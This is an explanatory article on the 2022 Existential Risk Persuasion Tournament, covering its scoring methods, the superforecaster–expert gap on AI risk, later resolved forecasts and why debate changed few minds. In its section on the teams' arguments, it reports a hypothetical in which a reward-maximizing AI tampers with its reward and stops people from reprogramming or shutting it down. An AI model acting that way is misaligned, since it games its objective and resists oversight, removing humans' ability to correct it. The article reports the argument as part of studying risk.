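# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the origins of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk

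## How the 2022 tournament was designed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. A team around the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger paid 169 people to estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics and other threats were to devastate humanity by 2100, and to try to persuade one another. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 80 experts on the threats. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

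In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Karger and Tetlock run with Josh Rosenberg, tried to find out why. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical, for an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would change their minds and then look for it together.

### What a superforecaster's record covers

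The first superforecasters came from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's entry in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the early 2010s. Participants estimated the probability of events such as changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of an untrained control group's forecasts by 60%. The superforecasters were the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom the project moved into elite teams.

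The superforecasters' track record is good evidence of skill at short-range questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports horizons of a few weeks to several months. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger listed typical subjects such as the winner of a foreign election, the price of gold, and whether protests would break out in some country. The horizon for a question about 2100 is more than a hundred times as long, and nobody who answers it will be able to learn from the result.

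Small probabilities add a separate difficulty. Karger said that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Estimates of extinction risk are mostly a few percent or far less. Someone who can reliably tell 30% from 70% may never have been tested on telling one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. Tetlock did not assume that the skill would carry over, and presented the tournament as a way to explore how much predictive value human judgment has in such domains.

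### The scoring problem

Ordinary tournaments motivate people with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The usual choice is the Brier score, one version of which is 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. These rules can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, which for a question about 2100 will be after nearly everyone who answered has died.

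In March 2022, three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* described the difficulty of scoring forecasts about extinction. Organizers can score short-run questions rigorously, but how much those questions bear on extinction is debatable. Questions about extinction itself are clearly relevant, but a rigorous answer may come decades too late for anyone to act on it. The delay may also make the forecasts worse, because people who must wait ten or twenty years for a result feel less accountable for their forecasts, and Tetlock's earlier research suggested that forecasters with slow feedback rely more on their pet theories.

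Karger and colleagues accepted much of the objection that forecasting so far ahead is wasted effort because accuracy quickly falls to chance. They expected the useful participants to be people who update their forecasts well over one to five years, in time for small policy adjustments. They thought even this modest foresight would be very valuable with so many lives at stake.

They also wanted to replace the Brier score with a logarithmic rule, ln(f), where f is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If one forecaster gave an event a 0.1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and it happened, their Brier scores would be 1.996 and 1.9996, both close to the worst possible score of 2. Their log scores would be −6.9 and −9.2. A forecaster who gave the event no chance would get a log score of minus infinity, which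 no other forecasts could offset.

Some scholars would penalize underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, since missing a real threat is the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues opposed this because it gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They preferred to collect honest probabilities and let policymakers weigh the stakes afterwards.

### Reciprocal scoring

One of their remedies was to score forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, splitting them into independent groups, and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median, and organizers can pay it within days.

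The argument that guessing other people's guesses can lead to the truth is game-theoretic. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win money only if all three answers match. Matching on any of these answers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own answer alone. They can therefore win as much by all answering 0 as by all doing the modeling.

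Suppose Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group does, and everyone expects careful people to arrive at the same number. The only equilibrium left is 500 million, because any other answer would not match Anna's.

The method depends heavily on those assumptions, and Karger and colleagues discussed several ways they can fail. A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased has a reason to report the biased answer, but they argued that this is a poor bet when the other group has a proven record. A forecaster with private information has a reason to leave it out, since the other group will not have used it. To address this, they recommended large teams. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To discourage laziness, they suggested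 making contributions to team discussion visible and having outside judges assess the written explanations.

None of this protects against a mistake that both groups share, as Karger and his coauthors conceded in the 2022 proposal. In a randomized experiment, reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring, but the experiment used questions whose answers soon became known, so using the method for questions about 2100 is an extrapolation.

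### Rewarding persuasion

As the other remedy, Karger and colleagues proposed a "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament", in which teams exchange rationales, the written explanations for their forecasts, and earn credit when a rationale moves the other team in the right direction. They thought that probabilities alone persuade few people, and that a forecast's accuracy does not always reflect the quality of the reasoning behind it.

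The direction matters because a reward for movement alone would be a reward for rhetoric. A team that favored a carbon tax, for instance, might exaggerate how fast extreme weather was worsening. The proposed measure therefore compares each reader's accuracy before and after reading. For a rationale with N readers it is the average of

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

where p is the reader's probability beforehand, Δ is the change after reading, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take a reader who moves from 40% to 60% on an event that then happens. The squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, so the rationale earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Had the event not happened, the same rationale would have lost 0.20.

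Rationales earn very little credit when the event is rare. One that moves a reader from 6% to 1% on an event that never happens earns 0.0036 − 0.0001 = 0.0035, less than a fiftieth of the credit in the first case. The proposal also allowed log scores here, which would give the second shift about an eighth as much credit as the first.

The larger problem is that the formula requires y, the actual outcome. The organizers could wait for the outcome of a question about 2024, but they have no y for extinction by 2100. They can observe only Δ, how far the readers moved, and not whether they moved toward the truth. Karger and colleagues called accountability to real outcomes the "epistemic backstop" of the whole exercise, but it was unavailable for the existential risk questions that gave the tournament its name.

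### What the tournament paid for

The incentives partly followed the proposal. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that for shorter-run questions, the organizers held grant money in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, a family that includes the Brier and log rules. For the long-run risks, they asked each participant for their own probability, a prediction of the superforecasters' answers, and a prediction of the answers from experts in that field. They rewarded accuracy only on the two predictions.

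The team based its published results mainly on the participants' own probabilities. This made the results easier to compare with earlier surveys of existential risk, which had also asked experts what they thought. But it means that nobody stood to gain from being accurate on the tournament's best-known numbers, the forecasts for 2100.

Reciprocal scoring fit the tournament poorly. In the original design, organizers randomly divide forecasters of similar standing, and everyone expects careful people to converge. The tournament's two target groups had different backgrounds, so a participant could easily expect their answers to differ. An AI expert who believed that superforecasters underrated the danger would earn the most by predicting that they would give a low number, even if the expert thought that number was wrong. The rewarded predictions are therefore better evidence of how well participants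 understood the other group than of what they thought was true. Karger described this understanding as a kind of accuracy worth measuring in its own right.

The tournament also offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2023 summary of the results. The institute was testing whether these two skills were early signs of who might be reliable about the distant future.

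### Recruitment, pay and funding

Tetlock's team advertised for participants in spring 2022 with *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members take a strong interest in existential risk. The team wanted people who had studied such risks, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It would pay participants $2,000 to $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. Ten people who filled in an initial survey would each win $2,000, and more accurate answers would improve their odds. Participants would receive a training module that had raised forecasting accuracy in a randomized trial. On the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team told applicants that they would compete on accuracy and on the persuasiveness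 of their rationales.

Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant for the tournament in the summer of 2021. Members of Founders Pledge, a group of entrepreneurs who commit part of their earnings to charity, paid for the March 2022 proposal. In the recruitment post, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy endorsed the project and said that Open Philanthropy had not funded it.

The organizers also wrote to academic departments, research labs, companies and think tanks, and about 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements. Of the 80 experts they chose, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, while 15 studied long-run risks in general. AI had the most experts because it had the most questions. (A forum post by Hadshar and FRI gives 80 superforecasters and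 89 experts, but the breakdown by field adds up to 80 experts.)

Karger called the participants a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the "AI experts" in the tournament's results are 32 people with relevant credentials and, often, a prior interest in catastrophic risk, who may not resemble AI researchers in general.

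### Four stages and the questions

Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields working together. Next, the organizers combined these teams, and superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again. In the final stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and updated once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in all.

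Participants started alone so that researchers could record what each of them thought independently, since people's views tend to converge once a group begins to talk. The sequence also let researchers see which kinds of contact changed people's minds. This worked for the main risk questions, but Karger acknowledged that for the shorter-run ones the team had too few early forecasts to compare with the final ones, because it had spread people over too many topics.

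Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, with forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as the cost of the most expensive AI training run, and could answer more of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives a count of 172 questions in total, while Karger gave a loose estimate of 50 to 100. The larger figure probably counts each date as a separate question.

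The team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from public annoyance to human extinction. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people in 2022) within five years. Extinction meant that the world's population fell below 5,000. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity within five years would therefore count as a catastrophe but not as extinction, because about 80 million people would survive.

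## The gap between superforecasters and AI experts

When forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, the median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 2.13%. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38% respectively. The table lists these medians and those for earlier dates, as Hadshar published them, along with two measures of the gap between the groups. The median is the middle answer in a group, so a few very high forecasts can't pull it up as they would an average.

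| Question | Group (number answering) | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| | Difference in percentage points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
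| | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| | Difference in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts is largest for 2030, and the difference in percentage points is largest for 2100. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', at one in 5,000 against one in a million. The difference in points matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths are proportional to it. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people. Using that minimum, the 2100 gap of 9.87 points amounts to about 79 million expected deaths, and the 2030 gap of 0.34 points to under 3 million. The ratio is more useful for judging how differently the two groups read the same evidence.

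The 200-fold ratio is probably not very reliable. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results cited a survey of the public in which people who answered extinction questions in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader replied that an effect of even three or four orders of magnitude would transform the results. The organizers had not given this effect much attention when they designed the tournament.

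The medians also differ on timing. More than nine-tenths of the superforecasters' extinction risk falls after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds of the experts'. The groups were closer on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to cause extinction. Dividing the median extinction risk by the median catastrophe risk for 2100 gives about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other, but they suggest that the groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would kill even a tenth of humanity.

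The four months of discussion had changed few minds even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Other published estimates fall on both sides of the experts' 3%. Hadshar lists an estimate of 1.9% for extinction by 2100 from the forecasting website Metaculus. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%, though his broader definition covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

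### AI compared with other risks

Participants also estimated the total risk from all causes. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Chance variation in who took part is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap on extinction. Another reader of the announcement noted that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for total extinction risk was only about twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times for domain experts. (These intervals concern the group's median. Each forecaster's own uncertainty could be far wider.)

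The Forecasting Research Institute said that the groups were furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms" and most similar on nuclear war. In proportion, however, they disagreed about extinction from nuclear war almost as much as about extinction from AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074% and the experts' was 0.55%, a difference of 0.48 percentage points, compared with 2.62 for AI. The experts' median was 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear war and 7.9 times for AI.

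Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This makes it harder to treat the gap as purely a dispute about AI, since it could also reflect a general difference in pessimism.

Superforecasters, usually cast as skeptical about AI, still thought it more likely than nuclear war or engineered pathogens to wipe out humanity. They put the risk of extinction from AI about five times as high as the risk from nuclear war. But they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4% against 2.13% for AI. Their medians imply that roughly one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in 54. For engineered pathogens, they put the risk at 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. Those two figures come from a survey after the tournament, because funders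 worried that discussing engineered pathogens in the tournament itself could spread dangerous information.

This helps explain how both groups said they would spend money. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to divide among the threats an additional $10,000 for reducing existential risk and the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each in both surveys. The organizers also asked how participants would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. AI again came first, except among superforecasters in the later survey, who put nuclear risk first and AI second.

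Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI risk was underfunded, so an extra dollar would do more good there even if nuclear war deserved a larger total budget. The wording of the questions may be another reason, since the $10,000 was for existential risk, where superforecasters ranked AI highest, and the $50 billion was for catastrophic risk, where they ranked nuclear war highest. But the wording can't fully explain the difference, because the same group had ranked AI first on the $50 billion question before the tournament. Although superforecasters thought an AI disaster was unlikely, they did not consider work on AI risk a waste.

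### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

A simple explanation for the gap would be that superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive much later than the experts did, or not this century. In the survey after the tournament, organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. The median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance.

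On that assumption, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without the assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures are lower than those in the table because they cover only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who answered the survey. The ratio between the groups fell from about 9 to 6, while the difference grew from 1.8 percentage points to 5. Different expectations about AGI could therefore explain some of the gap, but superforecasters still saw far less danger than experts did when both groups assumed AGI would arrive.

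A difference in wording weakens even this comparison. The tournament organizers had asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction. The survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "the probability of human extinction" given AGI and named no cause, so read literally it also covered extinction through nuclear war or a pandemic. The tournament medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the survey's figures given AGI. Many participants presumably took the survey question to be about AI, but some of the apparent rise may come from the wider wording.

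The organizers also asked about extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070. The median was 3% among superforecasters and 7% among experts, so the experts' figure was only a little over twice the superforecasters'. Another version assumed "transformative AI", defined as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. Superforecasters gave the same answers as for AGI, but experts gave lower ones, 3% by 2100 and 5% by 2200. The ratio between the groups was smallest for extinction by 2200 assuming transformative AI.

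### Near-term forecasts and what happened

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues wrote in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, their report on the 2023 follow-up study, that experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. This agreement made it harder to tell from the next few years of AI which group was right. Karger and colleagues similarly reported that individuals who were strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

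The outcomes suggest that this agreement was looser than it sounds. In a 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions whose answers had become known. Four of them concerned AI performance on well-known tests, and on all four AI did better than either group had expected:

- On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, experts had given a 21.4% probability to the result that AI achieved, and superforecasters 9.3%.
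- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, they had given 25% and 7.2%.
- On QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages, they had given 43.5% and 20.1%.
- For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when AI systems achieved one, they had given 8.6% and 2.3%.

The experts' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%. The experts' median forecast for the first AI gold medal at the Olympiad was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, so the experts were about five years too late and the superforecasters about ten.

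Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four outcomes gives the experts a product about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence that the experts had the better picture of AI progress if the outcomes were independent, but the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four. Each outcome alone favors the experts by a factor of between two and four, and the true weight of the evidence is somewhere between that and 65.

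The experts' advantage disappeared across the full set of 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in climate technology, as they had with AI, but their climate forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual total was 0.01 million.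 Expecting rapid progress made experts more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, though different experts answered in each field.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants could not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula and no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

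### Why the results do not settle the dispute about 2100

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the resolved questions were a poor test of skill at forecasting extinction risk. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which is why the simple formulas did so well. A forecaster who always expects things to stay the same would do well on such questions and would also give a low probability of extinction, whether or not extinction was unlikely. An expert could also be right about AI progress but wrong about its dangers, for example by foreseeing the Olympiad result but wrongly expecting very capable systems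 to escape human control.

Unless an AI catastrophe happens, waiting will do little to show which group's forecasts were better. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that no catastrophe would happen by 2030, and experts gave a 99.65% chance, so that outcome would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favor them by a factor of only 1.11, because the experts also thought that outcome was more likely than not. A catastrophe by 2100 would favor the experts by a factor of 5.6.

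Intermediate questions are more promising. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' expectations about AI progress, but it would not settle how dangerous AGI is.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

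The institute has since collected forecasts from a much larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including people from industry and academia, who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found few differences between experts and superforecasters in the first three months of results. Where they differed, experts tended to expect more AI progress, as they had in 2022.

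By spring 2026 that difference had narrowed or even reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Here AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047, while those in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. That is a large difference, though the definitions and participants also differ.

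Superforecasters also raised their ratings more than experts did when the institute repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Participants rated that impact on a ten-point scale of technological importance, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. On software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast.

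People can agree about AI progress and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes a survey from May and June 2026 in which participants estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance and experts 62%, so superforecasters were more pessimistic about smaller disasters.

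The survey also included a question that used the tournament's 10% threshold for catastrophe. Assuming slow progress to 2030 that leaves AI as a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

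The 30 AI experts who answered the catastrophe question in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 12% by 2100, without assuming rapid AI progress. The newer panel's experts gave a lower median even for the rapid scenario, and their median for the slow scenario was almost the same as that of the 2022 superforecasters. Part of the original gap may therefore reflect which experts signed up for a four-month tournament about existential risk. The institute's summary of the 2026 survey gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it is unclear whether superforecasters would still put the chance of an AI catastrophe several times lower.

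## Why four months of argument did not close the gap

### What the teams argued about

Each team in the tournament summarized its members' arguments about AI. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute sorted these into disputes about when advanced AI would arrive, how it could kill so many people, why it would do so, and whether humans could prevent it.

On timing, forecasters with low estimates doubted that making existing models larger would produce AGI, and noted that earlier predictions of imminent AGI had failed. Those with high estimates pointed to recent systems such as Google's language model PaLM and the code-writing program AlphaCode. They thought most researchers a decade earlier would have considered such abilities very unlikely by 2022.

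The two groups were fairly close on when advanced AI would arrive. In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that AI experts expected a system with a long list of advanced capabilities by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. The groups differed much more on the effects of such systems. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Superforecasters seem to have expected capable AI but doubted that it would quickly transform the economy, which fits the 13% chance they gave AGI by 2070.

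Many low estimates of extinction risk rested on the difficulty of killing almost everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, and that either group alone would exceed the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors. Another team compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to exterminate either because neither threatens it. Forecasters on the other side replied that people could die as a side effect of an AI's other actions. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers, and remote tribes would die along with everyone else.

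However, the argument about remote populations explains little of the gap. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, in which AI would need to kill only a tenth of humanity, yet the experts' median forecast for a catastrophe was still 5.6 times the superforecasters'.

The dispute about AI's goals was more theoretical. Some forecasters saw no reason for AI systems to harm people, or thought they would look for resources in space. One team's AI expert replied that an AI that maximizes a numerical reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to do its task. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or shut it down, and the AI would foresee this and stop them to protect its reward. The team added in its summary that the AI would need more and more computing power to keep raising its reward, and could eventually use up all the matter available.

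Forecasters with low estimates also expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from nuclear weapons, and armies to fight a hostile system. Others thought the appeal of efficiency would outweigh caution. For example, militaries might use AI to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack. One team cited a different forecasting tournament in which participants had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

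### Facts and chains of reasoning

Some of these disputes were about facts that a team could look up or wait for, such as the population of the Sahara or the next benchmark result. But the estimates depended more on how much people trusted long chains of reasoning about systems that nobody had built.

The question materials mentioned a well-known estimate of this kind by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. As Hadshar quotes it, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building powerful AI systems of the relevant type would become possible and affordable by 2070. If so, he estimated an 80% chance of strong incentives to build and use them. Assuming both, he gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive. If all three held, he gave a 65% chance that some systems would seek power in ways that did enormous damage. Multiplying the four probabilities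 gives about 14%.

Suppose a more doubtful reader answers 40%, 50%, 20% and 30%. The product is 1.2%, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, although the two never differ by much more than a factor of two on any step. This may be one reason debate achieved so little. Even if Carlsmith fully persuaded the reader on the third step, the reader's estimate would rise only from 1.2% to 2.4%.

One participant suspected that such chains are biased toward numbers around 5%, because people cannot properly imagine each step and so their estimates drift toward 50%. Four steps at 50% each multiply to about 6%, whatever the subject. A forecaster who believes this can find every step plausible and still put little weight on the final number.

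The forecasts for natural disasters fit this account. Experts and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction by 2100 from causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger took this as evidence that experts do not exaggerate every danger. Both groups could estimate the rate of asteroid impacts from a long historical record, but no such record exists for AI takeovers.

### Thin discussion

Many participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months but were of little use after the first couple of weeks. The organizers asked participants to focus on at least 15 of 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have dropped most of the questions to concentrate on when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

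The organizers tried to reward good discussion with cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. But one participant estimated that only about a third of the team joined in, and recalled a teammate who said that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered someone who, when asked how many humans would ever live in the future, gave a number below 100. These are anecdotes from a few teams, and another participant found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

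Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. Laird had often persuaded others and been persuaded in conversation, but could not recall either happening in a thread where people reply hours or days apart. During the tournament, Laird wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind each disagreement.

Dropout further reduced the exchange between the groups. The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, reviewed the tournament in 2024 and later had the language model Claude compare the reviews with the 2025 journal article. That comparison, *Deep Analysis*, reports that 72 superforecasters (81%) and 39 experts (49%) completed all four stages, so superforecasters heard from far fewer experts at the end than the recruitment figures suggest. The reviewers asked whether the organizers had considered how dropout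 might bias the results, and criticized the lack of training and the statistical treatment of uncertainty.

Participants were also not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. In the journal article, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, Karger and his coauthors say this may have been a mistake because people find it easier to change their minds in private. They suggest keeping judgments anonymous throughout the next tournament.

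Better discussion might have moved people further, but every team used roughly the same format, so the tournament can't show how much. Karger pointed out that critics can always say people would have agreed if they had talked longer. The institute tested that claim in its 2023 follow-up.

### Earlier estimates as anchors

The organizers also showed participants earlier estimates of AI risk, which may have anchored their forecasts, pulling them toward those numbers. A reader of Hadshar's post counted seven estimates in the materials, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that experts had been reluctant to stray far from them, while superforecasters were better at resisting their influence. The Unjournal's reviewers also raised the possibility of anchoring.

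A participant who had put extinction risk from AI at 22% thought the anchors had worked in the opposite direction, because people saw Toby Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's estimate as the extreme pessimistic view and did not want to go higher. Either effect is possible, but materials that both groups saw cannot explain the gap between them unless one group was much more easily influenced, which nobody tested.

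### Who knew what

The blogger Scott Alexander argued that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that some of the "AI experts" might have been people who built robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, split among a dozen other questions, was not enough to absorb the subject. McCluskey had a similar impression that many fellow superforecasters assumed recent AI progress was the same hype that had led to disappointment before, and could not get them to look closely enough to see why it might be different.

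McCluskey's main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how AI could understand causes. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of causation, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. That person probably had several other doubts that never came up. McCluskey thought neither group knew much that was new, and that many of the forecast changes may have been "the blind leading the blind".

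A participant who was skeptical about AI risk had the opposite complaint, that most of the worried people this participant met understood machine learning only superficially and had not engaged with the strongest technical criticism of their views. If both complaints were fair, each side could see gaps in what the other knew, which would explain why neither deferred to the other.

Readers also disagreed about which expertise mattered. One argued that expertise matters more for AI than for geopolitics, where anyone can look up how often similar events have happened. Another replied that extinction by AI would involve a struggle between AI and humanity, so forecasting it is partly a geopolitical problem, and superforecasters know more about geopolitics than AI experts do.

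*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a later survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI, partly supports both complaints about knowledge. Only 21% said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI that is more capable than humans, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

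Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish that, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim of exaggeration was also weak, at 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship program. They would know the vocabulary and share the concern, so they alone could produce part of the correlation.

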